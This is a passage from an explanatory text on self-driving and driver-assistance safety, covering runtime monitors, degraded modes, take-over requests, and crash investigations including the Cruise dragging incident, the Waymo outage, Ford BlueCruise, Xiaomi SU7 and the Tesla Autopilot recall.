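Finally, a runtime monitor can apply fixed rules to the AI's output. *Taming Silent Failures* tested the rule that the detector must give a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In one simulated run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. Over a window of twenty images, three low scores leave only 85% above 0.8, which breaks the rule even though the detector never lost the pedestrian completely.

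The detector failed in 31 of 100 simulated runs with difficulties such as rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 runs in ordinary conditions, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6% of runs, and a taxi that braked for no reason that often would be unusable.

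All these checks need a rule for how long a problem must last before the car reacts. If one bad image is enough, the car will constantly enter a degraded mode. If the software waits half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres before it reacts.

### Reduced modes and the final stop

Some problems leave a vehicle able to continue at a lower speed with longer gaps to other traffic, while others require a switch to a backup. Fu and colleagues ran three driving programs through the same simulated scenarios and concluded that switching programs at the right moment could compensate for a weakness in one, even if the other was less advanced overall. A simple majority vote is a poor way to choose between programs, because two sound programs can plan different routes around the same parked van. Fu and colleagues propose that each program evaluate the others' plans and that an arbiter choose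 the plan that looks safest. Their simulation was open-loop, so the programs' plans did not steer the car and the results could not show what would happen after a switch.

Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ranked its reduced modes in five "degraded states". These appear in the engineering consultancy Exponent's review of a 2023 crash, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator together with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

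| State | Problem | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Finishes its shift, then goes for service |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Completes the trip, with stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that puts the driving task at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slows gradually to a stop using backup functions, steering clear of places such as junctions |
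| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

States 3 to 5 end in a minimal risk manoeuvre. Designs differ, but the software generally has to do the following:

1. Determine which functions still work. For example, a car with no view to the rear should not change lanes.
2. Find the stopping places it can reach with those functions, such as a hard shoulder, the kerb or the current lane.
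3. Compare the risk of driving to each place with the risk of standing there. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, while one that pulls over may cross a cycle lane.
4. Carry out the manoeuvre with the hazard lights on, and change to a simpler stop if more functions fail.
5. Park, contact remote staff and stay there until someone releases or collects the car.

In a Level 3 car, a take-over request to the driver usually comes first.

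Comparing risks in step 3 relies on perception, but the vehicle may be stopping because its perception is poor. The term "minimal risk" is also too strong. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) explains that a "minimal risk condition" is merely a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Other available states may be safer.

### Reading the record

If cars often degrade in light rain on streets inside the ODD, their perception may be weaker than the developer believed, the ODD may be too wide, or the monitor may be too strict. Reviewers can tell a perception problem from an overly strict monitor by checking what the detector produced at the time. Perception is the likely problem if the detector missed or misplaced objects in 70 of 100 degradations, but if it did so in only 5, the monitor's threshold is probably too strict.

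A lack of degradation in bad conditions can be more worrying, because it may mean that the monitor does not recognise the system's limits. Suppose weather records show that a fleet drove through dense fog for 100 hours, and offline analysis with a larger model finds 200 pedestrians the cars missed. If the cars were in a reduced mode for only 40 of those misses, the monitor responded to 20% of the failures.

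When many vehicles degrade at once, they probably share a dependency. If each of 1,000 cars stops on average once in 500 hours, for unrelated reasons, the fleet will have about two stops an hour, and chance alone will almost never produce 20 in an hour. If the stopped cars are all in one district, engineers should look for a local cause such as failed traffic lights or a mobile network outage. If they are in several cities and received the same software or map that morning, engineers should suspect the update first.

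A degradation can also result from a problem that its monitor was never meant to find, as happened in the Cruise crash.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on, dragging her about 6 metres. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data.

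| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts to a slipping wheel |
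| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. After an impact, the software used the positions of tracked objects just before contact to determine which side of the car had been hit. The woman was so low and close that the lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a less severe response, a stop in the outermost lane.

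The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. If the map had been right, the car might have stayed where it was, even though the software had misjudged the impact.

To avoid dragging the woman, the software had to locate her. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. A better pedestrian classifier would not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

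The car stopped because a check on its wheels detected a discrepancy. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made the left rear wheel rotate differently from the others, and the software responded as it would to a malfunction. A monitor for faults had caught the effect of a functional insufficiency, more or less by luck. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

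Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop, but the car took three seconds to stop. Even from the manoeuvre's top speed of 12 km/h, firm braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 0.7 seconds. Koopman points out that Cruise's definitions call for a gradual stop in this state, which fits the data better. Stopping gradually is sensible when a car's computer is failing in moving traffic, but it is a bad choice when someone is underneath the car.

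Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over and they had no chance to intervene. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move after a collision until the software has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be under the vehicle.

Koopman also criticises the driving before the crash. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman concludes that the car could still have stopped in time, while Exponent says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the robotaxi's lane, would just have prevented contact.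 This leaves no time to detect her there. But Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own figure, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last moment when braking would have prevented contact.

Cruise paused driverless operation on 26 October. It recalled 950 units of its driving software (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023), having searched past driving data and run simulations for about three weeks to find out when the problem could recur. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. NHTSA (2023) noted that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. The recall report does not mention the mislabelled map, which had also contributed.

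Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, on 3 October, described the Nissan's collision and the robotaxi's impact but left out the pull-over and the dragging, although the form asked what happened after the crash. An investigator relying on it would have looked at the wrong part of the system. Quinn Emanuel found that the paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging. More than 100 employees had known about it before that morning's meetings with officials. In its ten-day update, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. Only the 30-day report, in November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward, which Cruise added at GM's urging.

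At meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 3 October, Cruise's staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing that part properly. NHTSA received the full video later the same day, but the DMV did not get a copy for ten days. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

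Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof that Cruise meant to mislead them. This conclusion deserves some caution because the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also notes that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Exponent also worked for Cruise, and its published analysis has large redactions. The technical findings are probably more reliable than the findings about intent, because some of them are unfavourable to Cruise, such as the finding that an attentive human driver would not have driven on.

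### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and blocked traffic.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, though, a car requests a remote employee's confirmation that its plan is safe. The employee responds, but the car still does the driving. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but that requests for confirmation rose so sharply that some cars had to wait for an answer and added to the congestion.

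The procedure had worked in smaller outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. It could fail suddenly in a large one because a backlog builds once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. For example, if 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, the team can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 cars every minute, so after a quarter of an hour 150 cars are waiting, the last of them for nearly four minutes. Each car's request may be reasonable on its own, but the procedure depends on cars not all needing help at the same time.

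Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is difficult to resolve if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. A remote employee could correctly tell one car to proceed, but it would be unable to move because another robotaxi was in its way.

The robotaxis may also have shared a dependence on mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out these networks, and described the risk of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo's explanation concerns slow answers rather than lost connections. Hiring more remote staff would help with a backlog but not with a network outage. An engineer could tell the two problems apart by comparing when each car sent its request, when the request arrived and when someone answered.

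Waymo (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. This does not explain why the robotaxis stopped, though it may be true of the city's traffic as a whole. Koopman told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". His description fits Waymo's account quite well, since the company could have limited the service before the backlog grew.

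As the outage continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. The company then announced changes to its emergency procedures and first responder training, and a software update that gives the cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should reduce the number of confirmation requests even if the mobile network fails. It also removes some human checks, so its effect on safety depends on how often those checks had prevented a bad crossing. The 7,000 successful crossings do not show how often this happened, partly because they include crossings that a human confirmed.

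### Penalising cars for stopping

If regulators and the public judge a company by how often its cars stop, the company has a reason to reduce stops, either by improving the cars or by making the monitors less sensitive. Making the monitors less sensitive is easier. At least until it hits someone, a car that continues through fog without recognising its limits will look better than one that pulls over.

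The Cruise crash gives this objection some support. Before the crash, the city had complained repeatedly about blocked streets and obstructed emergency vehicles, and in August 2023 a long line of the company's robotaxis had stopped in the North Beach district. Two months later, a Cruise car moved after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. Koopman suggests that the criticism may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly after a collision, but neither of the commissioned reviews set out to examine the company's safety culture.

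Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, quotes Elon Musk's claim that the outage left Tesla's robotaxis "unaffected", and a rider who thought it "better safe than sorry" for Waymo's cars to stop. Tesla's cars in the city had a person in the driver's seat at the time, so they are a poor comparison for cars without a driver. The rider's argument is reasonable for a single car at a dark junction but much weaker for a whole fleet, because hundreds of stationary cars can obstruct emergency services during an earthquake or a fire.

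Reviewers would therefore do better to judge whether each response suited the situation than to count stops. They should start from a sample of difficult situations, including those in which the car carried on. Suppose two companies' cars each encounter dense fog 100 times, and in 60 of those encounters their perception falls below an agreed standard. Company A's cars degrade 50 times and company B's 5 times. A has ten times as many degradations, but its cars fail to respond in at least 10 of the 60 encounters, compared with at least 55 for B.

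The reviewers also need to check where each car stopped, how long it stood there, whom it blocked and whether it moved again before anyone knew that it was safe. A company could still argue about which situations were difficult, so someone else should choose the sample. The review would cost more than a count, but it would remove most of the incentive to make the monitors less sensitive, because driving on in bad conditions would also count against the company.

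## Take-over requests and human interventions

When a car reaches a limit, it can sometimes hand over to a person in the driver's seat instead of stopping. "Take-over" can refer to three different events, which support different conclusions.

| Event | What it shows about the system | What it shows about the person |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks the driver to take over | It recognised a limit or a fault | How quickly and how well the driver responds |
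| The driver intervenes unasked | It may have missed a problem, or the driver may simply have wanted to drive | The driver was probably paying attention |
| A test driver disengages the system | Its behaviour worried a trained person or met a company's criterion for stepping in | Very little about ordinary customers |

What a driver's intervention without a take-over request shows about the system depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to notice problems, so braking for an obstacle that the car did not respond to is part of the design. At Level 3, the manufacturer claims that the system handles everything within its ODD until it issues a take-over request. If a Level 3 driver has to take the wheel without such a request to avoid a crash, the claim was wrong in at least that case.

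Engineers also have to separate necessary interventions from harmless ones, such as a driver taking over to stop for coffee. They can replay the recording in a simulator without the driver's input. If the simulated car hits something, the driver probably prevented a crash. As in shadow mode, the other road users cannot react to what the software would have done, so the replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs.

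### What happens when the car asks

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. A take-over request under this regulation has five steps:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It also shuts off any film or other entertainment on its own displays.
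2. The car continues to drive. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the road.
3. Within four seconds, the car escalates the warning, which must now include a vibration if the car is moving.
4. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
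5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The driver cannot use it again until the next time the car is started.

The timing of a take-over request depends on the reason for it. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

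At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds for the driver to take over covers 361 metres. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. Unless the car slows down while it waits, it needs more than half a kilometre in which it can still drive safely. If it detects roadworks 200 metres ahead and the driver takes over within three seconds, no harm results, but the incident still shows that the car detected the roadworks too late to cope if the driver had not responded.

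The car must also check that the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, from the last 30 seconds. Without them it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a take-over request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and a ten-second request. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 kilometres before it began to stop. This is acceptable only if the system can drive without help for that long.

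### How long people take

Researchers usually measure take-over time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and they responded faster in urgent situations. Take-over times also varied more from person to person in conditions where the average was longer.

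A manufacturer needs to know how long the slowest drivers take to resume control, rather than the average time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of them would therefore not yet have taken control when Regulation No. 157 allows a car to begin stopping, although a more insistent warning would probably have made them respond faster.

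Drivers can respond quickly to a take-over request and still respond badly. In a simulator experiment published in 2013 as *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse afterwards. Engineers therefore measure how hard the driver brakes, whether the car stays in its lane and how close it comes to other vehicles, as well as the take-over time. A driver who swerves into the next lane after two seconds has a shorter take-over time than one who looks in the mirror and changes lanes after five, but the second response is safer.

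Simulator results are an imperfect guide to real use because participants cannot get hurt and usually expect something to happen within the hour. A customer who has used the system every day for a year may no longer expect anything to happen.

### Pressing the wrong control

Road tests can reveal problems that measuring time would miss. For *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf. A car's human-machine interface (HMI) consists of its displays, sounds and controls. The BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, works in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

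In one test, the traffic ahead sped up a few seconds after the driver had switched the system on, and the car immediately issued a take-over request. The car was well positioned in its lane and the gap ahead was growing, so he pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. He was touching the steering wheel too lightly for the car to detect his grip, and the system does not respond to the pedals until the driver holds the wheel. He then gripped the wheel and drove off.

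The car followed Regulation No. 157, under which a driver can switch the system off with a pedal only while holding the wheel. This rule prevents an accidental pedal press from leaving nobody steering. But a driver who presses the accelerator and gets no response may conclude that the car has broken down. As van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest, the car could have prompted the driver to grip the wheel.

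In another test, the car approached roadworks and displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon", without a countdown. The driver took this as an early reminder, but the take-over request came sooner than he expected. He was watching the road and responded promptly. A driver reading a phone might have missed the message.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues use the term "mode confusion" for a mismatch between the driver's understanding of the system and its actual behaviour. They cite an on-road study of Level 2 cars in which some drivers believed the car was steering when it was not. Often they discovered the mistake only when a researcher told them.

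The TNO tests show that a log entry such as "driver responded after six seconds" can be misleading, because the driver may have responded after one second in a way that the car did not accept. The tests demonstrated a method with one car and a few expert drivers, so they cannot show how often customers press the wrong control. Van der Ploeg and colleagues also did not measure take-over times.

### When a missed request refutes an assumption

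A single unanswered take-over request disproves the assumption that every driver will respond in time. A realistic manufacturer assumes a response rate instead. Suppose it assumes that 99.9% of drivers will take over within ten seconds, and so expects two unanswered requests in 2,000. If ten go unanswered, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 20,000 if the assumption were right and the events were independent.

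The ten events should be investigated further before anyone decides on a remedy. If all ten involved one driver who sleeps on the way to work, the system should probably be made unavailable to that driver. If they involved ten drivers watching videos on their own phones, the warning may be too weak, because the car can shut off its own displays but not a phone. If the drivers all responded by pressing the accelerator without holding the wheel, the designers were wrong about how people take over.

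Level 2 systems depend on a stronger assumption, that the driver is watching the road the whole time and will act unprompted. These systems do not have to keep driving for ten seconds after a warning, and sometimes they give no warning because they have not detected the problem. Three recent cases tested this assumption.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, China, and three people died. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's Level 2 system for motorways. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days after the crash.

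| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver switches the system on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering and braking |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, with a last known speed of about 97 km/h |

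The obstacle warning came two to four seconds before the impact, and the car travelled roughly 60 to 120 metres in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 113 metres to stop from 116 km/h. Even a good response might therefore not have prevented the crash.

According to the timeline, the driver responded about a second after the warning, which is faster than the average in most experiments. The case therefore counts against the assumption that a driver who responds to a warning will have enough time. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks earlier and slowed down without a warning, but the two earlier alerts suggest that this driver was not always attentive.

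Xiaomi said that it was cooperating with the police and that the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. The timeline comes from Xiaomi itself, and its one-second steps are coarse for a sequence that lasted at most four seconds.

In April 2025, China's industry ministry told car makers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do and to test software updates properly before sending them to customers. In September, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, and China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 SU7s. The regulator said the assistance system might not recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations adequately, which could lead to a collision if the driver did not intervene in time. Xiaomi's remedy was a software update.

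### Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways at up to 129 km/h. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but does not make rules, describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

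The cars' adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that adjusts speed, was designed to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h) according to the NTSB, or 62 mph (100 km/h) according to NHTSA. Ford chose this limit because radar and cameras can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking had no such limit, but it needed high confidence to react, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not have expected the system to do so in conditions like these.

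Above the threshold, the driver was therefore almost the only protection against hitting a stationary vehicle, and Ford offered hands-free driving at up to 24 km/h over the threshold. The owner's manual did not specifically state that the cruise control would ignore a stationary vehicle at these speeds, so Ford was relying on drivers to compensate for a limit it had not clearly explained.

A camera was meant to ensure that the driver watched the road. It issued an alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. At 120 km/h, the car travels about 160 metres each time the driver looks away for 4.9 seconds.

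In the San Antonio crash, the car was travelling at 120 km/h. During the last five seconds, the driver looked mainly at the central screen, where the car would have displayed directions to a charging station. He looked at the road for 0.4 seconds at most. None of his glances at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, which was well below the limit. The monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

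The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone, and was travelling at 117 km/h in roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. BlueCruise also did not require drivers to turn on the car's speed assistance, which they could set to as much as 32 km/h above the limit.

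The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and linked it to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and the poor integration of speed control as one in Philadelphia. It recommended that Ford's driver monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight.

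A Ford spokesperson pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism. A monitor that resets after 0.2 seconds, as its designers specified, is working correctly but has a functional insufficiency, which an inspection for broken parts would not find.

The main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash, so NTSB investigators do not know whether the sensors detected the stationary car. If they did, the weakness lay mainly in the rules for reacting to a detection; otherwise it lay in perception, and removing the speed threshold would not have helped. Another car had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, which shows that a driver could avoid it, but that car may have blocked the Ford's view until late.

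Interventions that the system did not request are evidence that the problem extends beyond these two crashes. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) covers an estimated 129,222 vehicles. NHTSA found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, but these counts also include other Ford models with similar systems. Among the reports without a crash, it identified a pattern of drivers who expected the car to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle and had to brake hard when it did not. These drivers were attentive enough to prevent a crash but had misunderstood what the car would do.

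NHTSA asked Ford for more information in June 2025, and Ford (2025) amended some of its answers that September.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. Its cars did not send the company data on airbag deployments. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes through data sent by the cars, so the NTSB doubts that the difference reflects safety alone. A manufacturer cannot use crashes it does not know about to check its assumptions about drivers.

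### The Tesla Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with steering. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall to resolve the investigation. Its software update made alerts more prominent, added checks, and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

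NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data for this analysis, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. This suggests that most of those drivers had time to respond and were not watching. NHTSA concluded that drivers' expectations of the system did not match what it could do, and that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for the freedom Autopilot gave drivers.

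NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and NHTSA's early tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse.

Crashes after an update do not prove that it failed, because even a good update would not prevent all of them. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know whether the crash rate per kilometre had fallen on comparable roads. The optional settings are a more basic problem. The recall was necessary because some drivers did not supervise the car properly, and those drivers are probably the least likely to choose stricter supervision.

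### Why California's disengagement counts misled people

For years, journalists and investors used California's mandatory annual reports to rank self-driving companies by the distance their test cars drove per disengagement. These rankings had several flaws.

Companies had considerable discretion over which disengagements to report. In 2018, Apple switched from reporting every disengagement to reporting only those it considered important, and its miles per disengagement rose from about one to about 2,000. The change made the reports easier to read, but the increase did not reflect a comparable improvement in the cars.

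The choice of route also affected disengagement rates. Suppose a company's cars average one disengagement per 20,000 kilometres on motorways and one per 1,000 kilometres in the city. If they drive half their distance on each, they average about 1,900 kilometres per disengagement. If the company moves 90% of its driving to motorways, the average rises to about 6,900 kilometres with the same software.

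The worst flaw was that companies had an incentive to tell test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would improve their figures but make testing more dangerous. Test drivers are there to intervene promptly, and the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which the safety operator was not watching the road, shows what can happen when they don't. A cautious company that told its drivers to step in at the slightest doubt looked worse in the rankings.

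The measure was also of little use once companies removed the driver, because a driverless car has no one on board to disengage it and a request for remote advice is a different event from a disengagement.

The reports were still useful for finding causes, as in Fu and colleagues' comparison of faults and functional insufficiencies. A company that kept its routes and driver instructions the same could also compare its figures from year to year. It would learn most from replaying each event to find out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

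In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that companies instead report specific events, including system failures that affect driving, immobilised vehicles, and hard braking. These events depend less on a test driver's judgement, and most can also occur in a car without a driver.

### Misuse by the driver or a flaw in the design

Manufacturers argue that the driver is responsible for a Level 2 car, which is generally also the legal position. UNECE states in UN Regulation No. 171 that assistance systems never take over the driver's responsibility. Ford instructed drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and the Philadelphia driver broke the law in several ways that had nothing to do with BlueCruise. Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date yet. A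 drunk driver might well have crashed without an assistance system.

Critics reply that people are bad at the kind of supervision the design requires. Watching a machine that almost never makes a mistake is tedious, and attention drifts. UNECE acknowledges in the same regulation that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. Halving the number of errors could therefore fail to reduce crashes if drivers also become half as likely to catch each one.

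A test-track experiment suggests that stricter monitoring of drivers' eyes and hands would solve only part of the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed even though they had their eyes on the object and their hands on the wheel, so a gaze camera would have rated them as attentive. Many had expected the car to deal with the object.

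Van der Ploeg and colleagues define abuse as driving by someone who is incapable of taking over when necessary. They explain that ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but not abuse, because abuse is unpredictable. By this definition, the standard would cover the distracted driver in San Antonio but not the drunk driver in Philadelphia. However, drunk driving is common enough for manufacturers to estimate how often it will happen, so it is odd to call it unpredictable. The NTSB wants new cars to detect impaired drivers, which would mean designing for drunk driving.

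If stricter monitoring means that a car sounds an alert whenever the driver looks at a mirror for too long, drivers will cover the camera or stop using the system, and any safety benefit of the assistance will be lost. This risk is a good reason to test monitors on real drivers, but it does little to justify a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds.

An engineer can fault both the driver and the design, even though a court may have to decide who was to blame. In San Antonio, the driver should have been watching the road, and Ford should not have relied on a monitor that rated him as attentive. Blaming only the driver would leave the same timer in every other car with that software. Ford also has far more control over the timer than over its customers' habits.

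## Emergency manoeuvres, needed and mistaken

When a collision is a second or two away, there is usually no time to hand control to a driver, so the car has to brake or swerve by itself. A record of hard braking does not show whether the braking was necessary, and engineers may have no record of times when the car should have braked and did not. Engineers can sort emergency manoeuvres into four kinds.

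| Kind | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Needed because another road user erred | A driver runs a red light and the car stops in time | The protection worked, and there may be nothing to fix |
| Needed because the system perceived or planned too late | The car brakes hard for a pedestrian who had been in view for several seconds | Braking made up for a weakness in perception, prediction or planning |
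| Carried out with no real hazard | The car brakes hard for a cyclist who is waiting at the kerb | The software misjudged the scene, or a component failed |
| Needed but absent | The car drives into a cyclist without braking | The software failed, and so did every safeguard behind it |

This classification differs from legal fault. The following driver is usually legally at fault in a rear-end crash, even when the car in front braked unnecessarily. A company that sorts its incidents by legal fault could therefore record its own cars' false braking as other drivers' mistakes.

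### Two stops without contact

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) and starts to brake 0.5 seconds after its software confirms that there is a pedestrian ahead. If the pedestrian is *d* metres away at confirmation, the car needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² / (2(d − vt))

where *v* is the speed and *t* the reaction time. The car covers 6.7 metres before it brakes. If the software confirms the pedestrian at 40 metres, 33.3 metres remain and the car needs about 2.7 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. At 20 metres, only 13.3 metres remain and it needs about 6.8 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

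Neither stop ended in contact, but the second left only 3.3 metres to spare. On a dry road where the car could brake at 9 m/s², it needed 16.7 metres to react and stop. If the software had taken another quarter of a second, the car would have used up the remaining distance. On a wet road that allowed only 6 m/s², it would have hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h.

To decide what kind of emergency this was, an engineer has to know when the pedestrian first became visible. If she was in plain view at 60 metres, the software took three seconds to confirm her, and the hard braking resulted from late detection. If she stepped out from behind a van at 20 metres, the software confirmed her at once, though the planner may still have driven past the van too fast. Measures such as time to collision show how small the margin was, but not what made it small.

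A late manoeuvre can also follow a failure to understand a whole scene. Zoox's 2026 recall report describes an empty robotaxi that encountered heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with cones. The car drove in and only then braked hard while trying to steer away. In the last few seconds it was reacting to an obstacle, but the more important question is why it drove into the smoke.

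### The Uber crash in Tempe

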